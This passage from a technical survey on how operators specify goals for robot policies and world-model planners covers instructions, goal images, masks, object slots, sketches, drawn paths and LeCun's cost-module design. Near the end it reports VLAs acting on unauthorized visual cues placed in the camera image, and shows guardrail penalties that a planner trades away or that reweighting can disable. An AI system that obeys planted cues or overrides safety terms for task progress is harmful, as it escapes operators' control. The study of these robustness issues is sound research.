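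π0.5 succeeded in 18.8% of trials when the instruction included only a purpose, with no action, object or destination. That is half its success rate with complete instructions. Some successes with vague instructions may be lucky guesses, perhaps because some scenes offer only one obvious thing to do. A test with an empty instruction would measure how often the policy does the right thing without being told the task.

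Complete instructions didn't make performance reliable either. When π0-FAST received the same commands one at a time, its success on tasks with several events rose from 8.2% to 19.5%. The simulator determined when each step was done, which a real robot would have to detect itself. Moving the arm back to its starting pose between steps added another 11.8 points for π0.5 and 5.8 for Cosmos3-Edge. Many failures on longer tasks therefore weren't caused by missing information in the instruction.

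### Position and purpose

Pictures did best where the task depended on an exact position or pose. Participants in the study by Mahadevan and colleagues often needed complicated sentences to say where an object should go, for example to the left of a big potato for an onion, but could drag it there in the picture. The subgoal images for π0.7 likewise show a grasp that would be tedious to describe.

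Nair and colleagues point out that instructions set the scope of a task better than goal images do, for example by asking for any marker on a desk. An instruction such as "move right" has no final state to photograph. LOReL could still follow it, because its network compares each predicted image with the initial one. It could not follow "close the drawer slowly", because the network receives only two frames, which don't show how fast the drawer moved.

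Instructions can also state a purpose, but the policies that Xu and Wu tested did much worse with purposes than with outcomes. An outcome such as "The mug should be on the shelf" describes an end state, much as a goal image does, and the policies followed such instructions almost as well as direct commands. To act on a purpose such as "I want the mug out of the toddler's reach", a robot has to work out which places are high enough, and the policies often failed at this kind of inference. CLIPS could make such inferences because it had an explicit model of the user's goals and plans, which a language input alone does not provide.

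## Stating which parts of a scene matter

If a robot can't infer which parts of a photograph its operator cares about, the operator can try to mark them. This gives a partial goal, which fixes some features of the end state and leaves the rest open. For the mug, it might fix the place on the shelf but not the final positions of the arm, the glass and the window blind. Latent distance to a photograph covers everything the encoder registers, so a planner needs a different cost function for a partial goal.

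### Goals as sets of end states

Batra, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Rearrangement*, define a household task as turning a starting state into any member of a set $S^*$ of acceptable end states. A list of conditions $P_i$ can define the set:

$$S^* = \{\, s : P_i(s) \text{ holds for every } i \,\}$$

For the mug, one condition may be enough, such as "the mug is upright on the shelf". The robot usually receives a specification derived from $S^*$ rather than the set itself. The paper distinguishes five kinds, here with kitchen examples:

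| Kind of goal | Example | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Geometric | The mug's target coordinates, or its full pose | Every object without coordinates |
| Image | A photograph of the mug on the shelf | Whatever the camera can't see |
| Language | "Put the mug on the shelf" | Where on the shelf |
| Experience | The robot explores the kitchen while the mug is on the shelf, and later restores that state | Which of the things it saw matter |
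| Predicate | on(mug, shelf) | Everything that no predicate mentions |

A video extends the image goal, and well-chosen camera positions can show what a single picture hides. For experience goals, Batra and colleagues suggest that the robot could also explore kitchens that are not in the goal state, to learn which differences matter. Predicates are the most precise, but someone has to write a test for each one, such as a threshold on an object's position or a classifier network.

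Latent distance replaces $S^*$ with a single point, the goal embedding. A photograph therefore specifies too much about the visible objects and too little about the hidden ones.

### A mask on the image

If the encoder keeps a separate embedding for each patch $i$ of the image, a designer can give each patch a weight $w_i$:

$$J_w = \sum_i w_i\, \lVert \hat z_{H,i} - z_{g,i} \rVert^2$$

Weighting all patches equally gives the full-image cost, in which a small object has little influence. The full-image cost that Mylonas and Spyropoulos use is an average over 256 patches, so a mug that covers four of them accounts for 1.6% of the terms. A mask sets the weight to 1 for the patches that matter and 0 for all others.

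Suppose that every patch that differs from the photograph adds 1 to the cost. The photograph shows the mug on the shelf and the arm folded away. Since then, someone has moved a glass, so six patches differ. The planner can't look far enough ahead to put the mug down and also fold the arm away. The mask covers only the four patches that show the mug in the photograph:

| Outcome | Mug | Arm | Glass | Jar | Full-image cost | Masked cost |
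|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mug still on the counter, arm folded away | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 | **14** | 4 |
| Mug on the shelf, arm beside it | 0 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 46 | **0** |
| The same, and the glass back in its old place | 0 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 40 | **0** |
| Mug on the shelf, arm beside it, jar broken | 0 | 40 | 6 | 5 | 51 | **0** |

With the full-image cost, the robot leaves the mug on the counter. With the mask, it moves the mug to the shelf and gets no reward for putting the glass back. But the mask also removes the penalty, however slight, that the full-image cost put on disturbing the jar.

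The masked cost has another weakness. It is 4 whenever the mug is completely off target, whether by 10 cm or by a metre, so it doesn't tell the planner which way to move. Liu and Ding (2026), in *DOCK*, tested whether masks help in practice on 21 tasks in simulated kitchens, where an arm has to bring an object to within 15 cm of its place in a goal image. The simulator executed every candidate plan, so all forecasts were exact, and it also supplied the masks. These are the numbers of tasks solved with DINOv3, a successor of DINOv2, as the encoder:

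| Cost | Arm removed from the images | Arm visible |
|---|---|---|
| All patches | 8 | 3 |
| Patches where the object should be | 8 | 2 |
| Patches where the object is | 2 | 3 |
| Both sets of patches | 3 | 1 |
| One average embedding for the object | 9 | 5 |
| Distance between the centres of the object's masks | 9 | 8 |
| DOCK | 15 | 12 |
| True distance | 15 | 15 |

Masking patches did not help and often did harm. The distance between mask centres ignores appearance, yet with the arm removed it had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the object's true distance from its goal. The correlation was 0.35 for the average embedding and close to zero for all the patch costs. A cost that selects the right object therefore also needs to measure how far that object is from its goal.

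DOCK adds that measurement with a small network $f$, which converts the object's average embedding into three coordinates. The planner then minimizes the distance between the coordinates for the predicted and goal images. Liu and Ding trained $f$ on 9,951 recordings of a simulated arm carrying objects. While the gripper holds an object, the joint angles give the distance the object has moved, so nobody has to label positions. Training also adjusted part of the encoder.

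DOCK solved 15 of the 21 tasks, including all ten that the best mask-based distance solved. With so few tasks, some of that lead could be luck, and the training recordings came from the same 21 kitchens as the tasks. In new kitchens with new kinds of objects, the best version solved six of nine tasks with the arm removed but only three with the arm visible. In one of the original tasks, the goal image didn't show the object, and the method abstained instead of planning towards something else.

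Someone still has to name the object, and a real robot would need a program to find it in the camera image. The planner also needs the object's mask in every predicted outcome, and a predictor that outputs only embeddings doesn't supply one.

*Sparse Planning in Visual World Models via Cost Gradients* (2026) presents a method that selects patches automatically to reduce the compute needed for forecasts. It keeps the patches to which the planning cost is most sensitive for the current goal. Because the selection depends on the planner's existing cost, a patch that matters only to the operator gets no priority.

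A mask can also be the goal. In *Dynamic Object Masks as Goal Representations for Visual Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a policy receives the camera image and a mask of the target object, which the system recomputes at every step. The mask can come from the simulator, the object's colour or shape, or an object detector. It identifies the object the robot should go to, but an operator who wants the mug moved to the shelf would also have to specify the destination.

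### Marked points

In early visual foresight, the user chose the relevant part of the scene by clicking on it. The model of Finn and Levine predicts where a marked pixel will go, and Ebert and colleagues turn this prediction into a cost. With $\hat P_h(p)$ for the predicted probability that the marked pixel is at position $p$ after step $h$, and $p_g$ for its target,

$$J = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_p \hat P_h(p)\, \lVert p - p_g \rVert$$

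Marking a pixel and its target position needs no labelled data beyond the robot's own random pushes, and the planner's objective keeps decreasing as the pixel approaches its target. But one pixel fixes only one point, so if the operator marks the middle of a mug, the robot can deliver it upside down. Specifying an orientation takes at least two marks.

The recent system PointWorld does something similar in three dimensions. According to *Does Latent Planning Survive Point Clouds?*, PointWorld plans towards target positions for a selected subset of points. This requires a model that predicts where individual points will go, and JEPAs do not predict this.

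### One embedding per object

An object-centric encoder divides an image into a small number of slots, each with an embedding that should represent one object. The usual method, slot attention, makes the slots compete for patches. Each patch's shares across the slots add up to 1, so a patch that belongs mostly to one slot contributes little to the others.

With one embedding $s_k$ per object, the operator could choose a set $C$ of relevant objects, and the cost would be

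$$J_C = \sum_{k \in C} \lVert \hat s_{H,k} - s_{g,k} \rVert^2$$

If $C$ contains only the mug, the goal does not depend on the glass. However, planners that use slots generally put every slot in $C$. *Causal-JEPA* (Nam, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) does this, so nobody selects which objects matter and the goal is still the whole picture. Its world model uses a frozen object-centric encoder and learns to predict some objects from the others. On Push-T, it succeeded in 88.7% of trials, compared with 91.3% for DINO-WM, using about 1% as many numbers per image. Planning 50 trials took 11 minutes instead of 96. The slots themselves did not improve planning, since combining them with DINO-WM's type of predictor gave a success rate of only 60.7%.

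Spieler, Villar-Corrales and Behnke (2026), in *Slot-MPC*, also compare all the slots, but their slots have no fixed order, so the planner first has to pair the predicted slots with those in the goal image. It chooses the pairing $\sigma$ with the smallest total distance:

$$J = \min_\sigma \sum_k \lVert \hat s_{H,\sigma(k)} - s_{g,k} \rVert^2$$

This could let the operator specify "any mug" in a limited sense. If two mugs look the same, either one can go in the spot on the shelf, provided the other ends up where the photograph shows a second mug.

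Slot-MPC learned its encoder and predictor from random exploration, and learned to propose initial actions from a small set of expert demonstrations. It stacked two blocks in 42% of trials and succeeded in 22% on a harder task called Square. DINO-WM never succeeded at either task, but it had no learned proposals. A version of Slot-MPC with learned proposals but no object slots reached 20% and 4%. On two simpler tasks, pressing a button and pulling a lever, the slots made almost no difference.

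Spieler and colleagues also tried comparing the slots' masks instead of their embeddings. Success fell to 30% on stacking and 10% on Square, because the background and large objects dominated the cost. Dividing the scene into objects therefore doesn't ensure that small objects have enough weight in the cost.

*Slot-JEPA* sets the weights automatically. It measures how much each slot's mask has to change to match the goal, $d_k$, and divides this by the average change $\bar d$:

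$$w_k = \mathrm{clip}\big(d_k / \bar d,\; 0.05,\; 5\big)$$

The clip function keeps the weight between 0.05 and 5. This stops an unchanging background from dominating the cost, but it can also work against what the operator wants. Suppose the scene has four slots, for a mug, a glass, a jar and a kettle. Someone has moved the glass, and it has to change by the same amount as the mug to match the photograph. The jar and the kettle don't have to change. The weights are then 2 for the mug and the glass and 0.05 for the jar and the kettle. The glass counts as much as the mug, so putting it back lowers the cost substantially. Disturbing the jar adds little to the cost because its weight is a fortieth of theirs.

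The cost for each slot is based on how far its mask has to move across the image to reach the target mask. This distance keeps falling as the object approaches its target, even when the two masks don't overlap. On Push-T, removing this part of the cost lowered success from 92% to 82%, a difference of five trials out of 50. On the simulated arm, Slot-JEPA succeeded in 86.1% of trials, compared with 35.2% for V-JEPA 2.1. Slots explain only part of that lead, since replacing just the predictor of V-JEPA 2.1 raised its success to 58.3%.

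### Merged, split and missing objects

Choosing objects works only if the slots correspond to objects, and training doesn't guarantee this. Slot-JEPA's encoder learns by reconstructing image features, and one slot may merge several objects or split one object. In the kitchen, each kind of error would change the goal differently:

- If the mug and a neighbouring glass share a slot, the operator can't select one without the other.
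- If the mug's handle has its own slot, selecting the slot for the body leaves the handle's direction open.
- If a small glass has no slot of its own and ends up in the background slot, the operator can't select it at all.

Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues (2026), in *Better Slots, Better Worlds*, found such errors in Causal-JEPA's encoder, which breaks up the objects in Push-T and mixes them with the background. To see how much this matters, they trained world models on a better encoder at different stages of its training. Success rates rose with how well the slots separated the objects (correlation 0.96), then levelled off. The fully trained encoder reached 84.7%, against 74.7% for the encoder that breaks up objects.

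The weaker encoder still reached 85.3% when the planner also received the robot's own position and the predictor used Causal-JEPA's training method. A cost function that sums over all slots can tolerate an object split across slots because it counts every piece, but one that covers only the mug's slot would miss any part of the mug held in other slots. The published success rates are therefore weak evidence of how well planners would work when the cost function covers only selected objects.

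Nazirjonov and colleagues add that the usual measures of slot quality are less informative when the relevant objects are small, as in OGBench-Cube. They would also be less informative for a mug on a distant shelf.

Even when the correct object has been selected, the embedding must encode its position precisely. Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, used a simulated stacking task that requires the robot's hand to be within 2 cm of its goal position and the cube within 4 cm. A linear probe could recover the hand's position from LeWorldModel's embedding only to within 3.2 cm. They therefore trained the model to make the quantities in the success criterion easy to recover from the embedding, without changing the planning cost. Success rose from 30.1% to 35.2% when this training covered the positions of both the hand and the cube, but did not change significantly when it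 covered only one. In a similar model with a frozen DINOv2 encoder, training on the cube's position alone lowered success by 7.7 percentage points.

This is another way to state what matters, but it happens during training. The benchmark's success criterion determines what the embedding has to capture, and an operator who cares about something else can't change that when supplying a photograph.

### Several acceptable end states

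An operator who would accept the mug at either end of the shelf could supply two photographs. The planner can then use the distance to the nearer one, where $Z$ is the set of goal embeddings:

$$J = \min_{z \in Z} \lVert \hat z_H - z \rVert^2$$

Each photograph still specifies the whole scene, so the goal is only as broad as the operator's set of pictures. Geometric goals can more easily cover a continuous range of outcomes. For example, in *SCOUT* (2026), a planner for scenes where objects block one another from view, a placement task succeeds if the object lies anywhere within a given region.

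A distribution can also express how much each feature matters. DisCo RL (2021), short for distribution-conditioned reinforcement learning, trains a policy that receives a probability distribution over end states in place of a single goal. The reward is the log-probability of the state that the agent reaches. A planner could use the same idea. If the distribution is a normal one with mean $\mu_j$ and standard deviation $\sigma_j$ for each feature $x_j$, the cost is, up to a constant,

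$$J = \sum_j \frac{(\hat x_j - \mu_j)^2}{2\sigma_j^2}$$

A program can estimate these numbers from examples of acceptable end states. Suppose the mug's position varies by 1 cm across the examples and the glass's by 20 cm. A mug that is 5 cm off then gets a penalty of 12.5, and a glass that is 20 cm off gets a penalty of 0.5. The person who supplies the examples thus sets the weights without writing them down. If the distribution also includes correlations between features, it can express a relation such as "next to the kettle, wherever the kettle is". On simulated manipulation tasks, DisCo RL did better than earlier methods on goal distributions it had not seen in training.

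A normal distribution fitted to the examples can peak at a state that no example shows, much as the averaged predictions of FF-JEPA's deterministic version can match no example. If half the examples have the mug at the left end of the shelf and half have it at the right, the distribution peaks in the middle. Using the distance to the nearest example instead avoids this error.

A success classifier learns the boundary of the acceptable set instead of a distribution within it. With $p(\text{success} \mid \hat z_H)$ for the classifier's output, the cost is

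$$J = -\ln p(\text{success} \mid \hat z_H)$$

Ebert and colleagues and Xie and colleagues used classifiers that need only a few pictures of a new task, because they first learn from examples of many earlier tasks. *Replacing Rewards with Examples* (2021) applies classification to policy learning, using examples of success instead of a reward function. In each case, whoever picks the examples decides what counts as success. A classifier can be wrong about outcomes unlike its examples, and a planner that searches for the highest score may find those outcomes. If every failure in the training set shows the mug off the shelf, the classifier may well label a mug on the shelf beside a broken jar a success.

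### Protecting what the goal leaves out

Any of these partial goals can free the robot from putting back things that people have moved, but can also remove the protection that a full goal image gives to whatever the partial goal leaves out. The experiments don't measure how much damage this causes.

A designer could restore some protection with an impact penalty that compares the rest of the scene with its present state instead of with the photograph. In the example with the mask, suppose each changed patch outside the mug and the arm adds 0.1 to the masked cost. Breaking the jar then adds 0.5 and putting the glass back adds 0.6, while moving only the mug adds nothing, so the robot moves only the mug. For this to work, the system has to tell the arm apart from the scene. Otherwise the 40 patches that change when the arm moves would add 4 to the cost, and leaving the mug on the counter would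 score just as well as moving it.

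## Drawn goals and drawn trajectories

An operator can also make a partial goal by drawing only what matters. For the mug, that might be a sketch of the desired result, with the mug on the shelf but without the glass, the blind or the pattern on the tiles. Or the operator could draw the desired movement as a line over the camera picture, from the mug to the shelf, for the gripper to follow. Most robots that accept such drawings use trained policies, not planners.

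### RT-Sketch

*RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024) describes a policy that takes a sketch of the finished scene as its goal. The researchers had about 80,000 recordings of a remote-controlled robot doing kitchen and office jobs but no matching sketches, so they trained a network to turn photographs into line drawings. They first trained it on 1,000 ordinary photographs, each with line drawings by five people. One person then drew the last frames of 500 robot recordings, including the countertop, the drawers and the relevant objects but leaving out the robot's arm, and the researchers trained the network further on these drawings.

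There are many valid ways to draw a scene. For a photograph $o$ with drawings $k^{(1)}, \ldots, k^{(5)}$, the loss therefore includes only the distance between the network's output $T(o)$ and the nearest drawing:

$$\min_i \lVert T(o) - k^{(i)} \rVert_1$$

The trained network turned the last frame of each recording into a sketch, which became that recording's goal. To vary the amount of detail, the training program sometimes coloured the sketch or replaced it with an edge-detected image or the original photograph. The policy receives the goal and its last six camera images, is trained to imitate the recorded actions, and never computes a distance to the sketch.

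Sundaresan and colleagues compared this policy with RT-1, an earlier policy that takes written instructions, and with a version of their own policy that takes a goal photograph. There were 15 scenes for each test. The table gives the average distance in pixels between where the object ended up and where it should have been:

| Test | Instruction | Sketch | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one object near another | 5.4 | 3.5 | 3.9 |
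| Pick an object from a drawer | 5.7 | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| Open a drawer | 4.5 | 3.3 | 5.0 |
| Close a drawer | 2.7 | 3.0 | 3.7 |
| Knock a can over | 7.4 | 5.4 | 5.6 |
| Stand a can upright | 7.8 | 5.1 | 4.2 |
| Extra objects in the scene | – | 4.8 | 8.0 |
| Ambiguous instruction | 8.0 | 4.5 | – |

People who didn't know the system also watched videos and rated, from 1 to 7, whether the robot had done the task and whether the objects were in the right places. With extra objects in the scene, the sketch policy's ratings were 1.5 times the photograph policy's for the task and 1.6 times for object placement. With ambiguous instructions, its ratings were 2.4 and 2.8 times RT-1's.

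The second comparison partly reflects RT-1's small vocabulary. Some of the "ambiguous" instructions, such as one to move the left apple near the orange, would be clear to a person, but RT-1 had not learned such spatial references. A newer language policy would probably do better.

In ordinary scenes, the sketch policy was about as good as the others, and in a few cases it was worse. The sketch and photograph policies usually moved a can to the right place but left it lying down. RT-1 stood cans upright, although its pixel error was the largest of the three. RT-1 was also slightly more precise at closing drawers.

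### Drawing skill

The sketch policy's results also depended on how the sketches were made. In most tests, people traced over a photograph of the finished scene. When they looked at the photograph but drew on a blank canvas, the error in moving one object near another rose from 3.5 to 7.2 pixels, and the ratings fell from nearly 7 to around 4. The robot sometimes opened the wrong drawer because the drawing's perspective was inaccurate.

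Sketches by six other people worked as well as the originals, but they also traced goal photographs. An operator who already has such a photograph has less need for a sketch. Sundaresan and colleagues suggest tracing the robot's current view instead, which gives the right outlines for the shelf and counter. The operator would still have to draw the mug in its new place by eye, at the right size, and the tests did not measure how well people do this.

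### What an omitted object means

Suppose a glass is on the shelf, and the operator draws the shelf with only the mug. The operator may not care about the glass, may want it gone or may have forgotten it. Sundaresan and colleagues assume that a sketch includes everything relevant to the task, so they treat an omitted object as irrelevant. This assumption works for moving the mug, but an operator who draws an empty shelf because they want it cleared would need another convention.

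The test scenes contained extra objects that were not in the sketch, and the sketch policy mostly ignored them. The photograph policy often picked up the wrong object, and it kept retrying in 67% of trials, compared with 13% for the sketch policy. The training sketches also left out the robot's arm, although the arm was usually in the final frame, so training did not teach the policy to move the arm out of view when a sketch omitted it. Latent distance to a photograph, by contrast, tends to give the arm too much weight.

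Leaving out texture has a similar effect. A plain outline of a fruit can stand for any fruit of that shape, which helps if any of them will do. But the policy sometimes moved the wrong object to the right place, such as an orange instead of the sketched object. An operator who wants the blue mug would have to add colour or a word.

### RT-Trajectory

Gu, Kirmani and colleagues (2023), in *RT-Trajectory*, trained a policy to follow a path drawn over the camera view. The path's colour encodes time and, in one version, height. With $t$ for the time step, $T$ for the length of the recording and $h$ for the gripper's height,

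$$\text{red} = \frac{t+1}{T}, \qquad \text{green} = \frac{h_{t+1} - h_{\min}}{h_{\max} - h_{\min}}$$

If heights range from 0 to 80 cm, the path has a green value of 0.5 where the gripper is 40 cm up. A green circle marks where the gripper closes on an object, and a blue circle marks where it opens. Gu and colleagues call the version with height 2.5D and the version without it 2D.

A program drew the training paths. For each of about 73,000 demonstrations, it projected the gripper's recorded positions into the camera image and joined the points. This is hindsight labelling, since each path shows what the robot went on to do. At test time, a person draws the path with a mouse, clicks to mark where the gripper should close or open, and can enter heights for some of the points.

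The tests covered seven skills that were not in the training data. The policies in the last two columns learned from the same demonstrations:

| Skill | 2D path | 2.5D path | Instruction (RT-1) | Goal photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place fruit in a container | 75% | 75% | 0% | 8% |
| Stand an object up and move it | 33% | 50% | 17% | 0% |
| Move an object within a drawer | 67% | 100% | 33% | 17% |
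| Restock a drawer | 92% | 67% | 42% | 42% |
| Pick an object from a chair | 0% | 38% | 0% | 17% |
| Fold a towel | 75% | 75% | 0% | 0% |
| Swivel a chair | 0% | 70% | 17% | 50% |
| Overall | 50% | 67% | 17% | 26% |

RT-2, a language policy also trained on internet data, had an 11% success rate. Folding a towel was a new task, but the arm's movement resembled picking something up and putting it down, which the policies had learned. This resemblance is visible in a path but not in the words "fold the towel".

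Gu and colleagues chose the drawings in a way that favoured the drawn paths. For each scene, they tried several drawings on another copy of the 2.5D policy and kept the first that succeeded. They did not select the instructions this way. The goal photographs came from the last frame of the same attempts, so if every attempt at a scene had failed, its photograph would have shown a failure. Some of the drawn paths' lead over the other methods therefore comes from the choice of inputs.

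### Depth

A line on a flat picture doesn't show how far from the camera the gripper should be. Suppose the camera faces straight ahead, and the mug is 100 cm in front of it and 60 cm below it. The mug's distance below the centre of the picture is proportional to 60/100 = 0.6. Lifting the mug by 20 cm changes the ratio to 40/100 = 0.4, and so does pushing it 50 cm back along the counter (60/150 = 0.4). The same upward stroke can therefore mean "lift it" or "push it back".

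Gu and colleagues saw this confusion with their robot. Given the same line, the 2.5D policy lifted an object, while the 2D policy pushed it further away. The same confusion explains why the 2D policy never managed to pick anything up from a chair.

Other systems get the missing depth in different ways. In *PIVOT* (2024), a vision-language model chooses among arrows drawn on the image. Red arrows lead away from the camera, and smaller circles are farther away. *Sketch-to-Skill* (Yu, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2025) trained a network to turn flat sketches into three-dimensional paths, which were used to produce the first demonstrations for a reinforcement-learning agent. The agent reached about 96% of the performance of one that started from remote-controlled demonstrations. Drawing the same path in two camera views would also determine the depth, but *L2D2* (2025) suggests that people find it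 hard to picture how one movement looks from both.

*Robotic Visual Instruction* (Li, Gong and colleagues, 2025) uses a depth camera. For an arrow drawn from a mug to a shelf, the camera gives the right depth at the tail and the head. A point halfway along the arrow, where the mug should be in mid-air, would get the depth of the wall behind it.

### Arrows, traces and points since 2025

Li and colleagues argue that people find it hard to imagine and draw a robot arm's whole movement, so users of their system draw arrows to show how the object should move and circles to show where to grasp or press. Green marks the first step, blue the second and pink the third. A vision-language model turns the drawing into a program for the robot. The best version of the system succeeded in 87.5% of trials on eight real tasks, compared with 45% for CoPa, a system that takes written instructions. CoPa failed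 every trial of a task that required a particular path.

In simulation, the system that used drawings succeeded in 76.6% of trials, while Octo succeeded in 13.3% with goal images and 3% with instructions. The two systems also differed in other ways, so this comparison is weak evidence about drawings in general. Neatness had no consistent effect. GPT-4o correctly interpreted 97% of tidy, geometric drawings and 57% of casual ones, but Gemini 1.5 Pro did better with the casual ones.

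In *MolmoAct*, Lee, Duan and colleagues (2025) reduced the path to at most five points. They labelled the training data by having a vision-language model point to the gripper in every frame, so they didn't need to know the camera's position. *GuidedAttention* (2026) requires even less, only a few key points marked in the first image.

A policy has to be trained to interpret marks. *VP-VLA* (2026) adds a training loss so that the policy doesn't treat marks on the image as noise. In *Visual Prompt Guided Unified Pushing Policy* (2026), the user marks two points, and their meaning depends on whether the user selects the task of moving an object, grouping objects or separating them.

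*LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan et al., 2026) tested seven VLAs with arrows, written notes, signs and other cues placed in the camera image. The VLAs completed 0% to 61% of tasks when told to follow the cue, and 96% to 99% when ordinary instructions named the task. When the cue and the instruction indicated different tasks, no VLA ever completed the cue's task.

Without any instruction, the models completed the cue's task in 32 to 60% of trials. Qian and colleagues see a risk that robots will follow unauthorized cues. However, OpenVLA-OFT may have been repeating a familiar task in a familiar scene, since it scored 59.8% without an instruction but 0% when told to follow the cue.

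Zou, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *RoboPrompt*, published a method in October 2026 that adds drawings to existing policies without retraining them. A small separate model turns a point, a line or a rough direction into a draft action sequence $a$. The robot's policy normally produces actions by removing noise in steps, so the method mixes noise $\epsilon$ into the draft and lets the policy clean it up:

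$$z = (1-\gamma)\,a + \gamma\,\epsilon$$

The robot carries out the draft when $\gamma = 0$, and the drawing has no effect when $\gamma = 1$. Because $\gamma$ rises each time the robot replans, the drawing's influence fades. In tests with three policies, the robot moved in the indicated direction after at least 97% of interventions. Average progress on placing bread in a chosen toaster slot or pot also rose, for example from 59.6% to between 72% and 90% with π0.5. Each trial took two to five interventions, so the operator had to keep watching. After a five-minute introduction, six first-time users made about as much progress as experienced users but intervened more often.

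### A path without a clear end

A drawn path specifies how to reach the goal, which a picture of the end state can't do. *VARP* (2025) draws the robot's path on the final image of each attempt, so that a vision-language model judging the attempts can tell apart two that end in nearly the same picture.

But the path describes only the gripper's motion. A line that ends at the shelf, with a circle marking where the gripper opens, doesn't specify whether the mug should be upright, which way its handle should point, or whether anything else on the shelf may move. The policy fills these gaps with what usually happened in its training data.

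Policies also treat the path as guidance and can depart from it. When RT-Trajectory failed to open a drawer by its handle, it left the drawn path and pulled the drawer's edge. This flexibility often helps. With paths taken from videos of people picking things up, a program that followed the path exactly succeeded in 42% of trials, compared with 94% for the 2D policy and 100% for the 2.5D policy. But an operator who draws a detour around a vase can't be sure the robot will follow it. Gu and colleagues list making the robot follow the path more strictly near fragile objects as future work.

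### What a planner would need

A planner that compares embeddings could take a sketch as its goal image, but the encoder would also register that it is a drawing. Let $\delta$ be the difference between the embedding of the sketch and that of a photograph of the same scene. The cost is then

$$\lVert \hat z_H - (z_g + \delta) \rVert^2 = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 - 2\,\delta \cdot (\hat z_H - z_g) + \lVert \delta \rVert^2$$

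The last term is the same for every plan, but the middle term favours outcomes whose embeddings are closer to that of a drawing. If one coordinate records the mug's position in centimetres and $\delta$ adds 6 to it, the planner puts the mug 6 cm off target, even with perfect forecasts.

In the closest published test, Cui and colleagues used drawings to search for matching camera frames. For one cabinet door, CLIP found no correct frames, while MoCo, another image encoder, found 98%. For a second door, the results were exactly reversed, which an operator couldn't have predicted from the drawings.

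Their method of subtracting a "before" picture from an "after" picture could reduce the problem. With $k_0$ and $k_g$ for sketches of the present and desired scenes, the planner would minimize

$$\lVert (\hat z_H - z_0) - (\mathrm{enc}(k_g) - \mathrm{enc}(k_0)) \rVert^2$$

This cancels $\delta$ if it is the same for both sketches.

Alternatively, engineers could train two small networks, $f$ for sketches and $p$ for predicted embeddings, and use $\lVert p(\hat z_H) - f(k) \rVert^2$ as the cost. The network from RT-Sketch could supply matching pairs of frames and sketches. Training would also need mismatched pairs or a regularizer to prevent collapse. $p$ is meant to drop whatever sketches leave out, such as texture and the arm, so the people who draw the training sketches would help decide what the planner ignores. A third option is to turn the sketch into a realistic goal photograph, but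 Sundaresan and colleagues rejected this because image generators can add details that nobody drew.

A drawn path would be easier to add. V-JEPA 2-AC's actions are changes in the hand's position, so the planner can add them up to get the position $x_h$ after each step. With $p_h$ for the matching point on the drawn path, the cost could be

$$\lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_h \lVert \mathrm{proj}(x_h) - p_h \rVert^2$$

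Here $\mathrm{proj}$ converts a position in the room to a position in the picture, which requires knowing where the camera is. The planner would get the end state from the goal image and the route from the path, since neither specifies both. Someone would still have to choose $\lambda$. If it is too small, the planner will cut across the detour whenever doing so brings the predicted embedding closer to the goal.

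## Are systems with explicit objectives easier to control?

An engineer could add a drawn path to a planner's cost function without retraining the world model. Yann LeCun argues much more broadly that people should be able to control an AI system if it acts only by minimizing stated costs and some of those costs are safety rules.

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) describes a complete system that includes the JEPA. An actor module proposes actions, the world model predicts their results, and a cost module gives each prediction a single score. The system carries out the first part of the plan with the lowest score, then plans again, as in MPC.

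### The cost module

The cost of a state $s$ is a weighted sum:

$$C(s) = \sum_i u_i\,\mathrm{IC}_i(s) + \sum_j v_j\,\mathrm{TC}_j(s)$$

The intrinsic costs $\mathrm{IC}_i$ stay fixed during training. For a robot, LeCun suggests terms for excessive force, dangerous heat and low energy reserves. Other terms could reward curiosity and contact with people, or penalize seeing people in pain. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason*, a summary of the proposal, also mentions violations of hard-coded behavioural constraints.

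The terms $\mathrm{TC}_j$ come from the critic, a trainable network that estimates future intrinsic costs. A memory stores past states with their costs. The critic receives the state at time $\tau$ and learns to predict the cost $\delta$ steps later by minimizing

$$\lVert \mathrm{IC}(s_{\tau+\delta}) - \mathrm{TC}(s_\tau) \rVert^2$$

If the gripper has often overheated a few seconds after reaching over the stove, the critic can heavily penalize the reach itself, even when the forecast ends before the gripper heats up.

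Another module, the configurator, sets the weights $u_i$ and $v_j$ for each task. LeCun is open to flexible changes to the critic but would allow only simple changes to the intrinsic costs, such as reweighting, because complex changes could make the safety terms hard to control. But reweighting alone can disable a safety term by setting its weight to zero. LeCun calls the configurator the "most mysterious" part of the proposal and leaves open how it would learn to choose subgoals.

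In a Harvard lecture, LeCun (2024), in *Objective-Driven AI*, divides the costs more simply. The task objective measures how far the outcome is from the goal, and guardrails are fixed safety terms that apply at every step of the forecast. The goal embedding belongs in the task objective, since it changes with every photograph. With latent distance as that objective and $G_i$ for the guardrails, the planner would minimize

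$$J = \lVert \hat z_H - z_g \rVert^2 + \sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_i u_i\, G_i(\hat z_h)$$

DINO-WM and LeWorldModel use only the first term.

In this formula, a guardrail adds a penalty that the planner weighs against the distance from the goal. Suppose touching the stove adds 300, and the detour around it leaves the mug 20 cm short at the end of the forecast, which adds $20^2 = 400$. The planner touches the stove because that gives the lower total. A planner could instead discard every plan that breaks a rule, but the robot would then need a fallback for cases where no plan passes. *SSL, JEPA, World Models and the Future of AI* (LeCun, 2025) includes this kind of hard constraint in a version of the design for planning physics experiments.

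### LeCun's case for controllability

LeCun's 2022 paper compares four ways to specify an agent's behaviour: programming it directly, giving the agent an objective, training it to copy an expert, and inferring an objective from what experts do. He argues that an objective is simpler to write than a complete behaviour and more robust, because the agent can find another way to meet it when conditions change. But if the objective is incomplete, the agent may meet it in a way the operator would have forbidden.

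The later talks contrast this with language models, which write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. If each token has a probability $e$ of leading away from every correct answer, an answer of $n$ tokens is correct with probability

$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

If each token has a 1% chance of being wrong, a 500-token answer would be correct 0.7% of the time. LeCun concludes that language models can't be made controllable without a major redesign.

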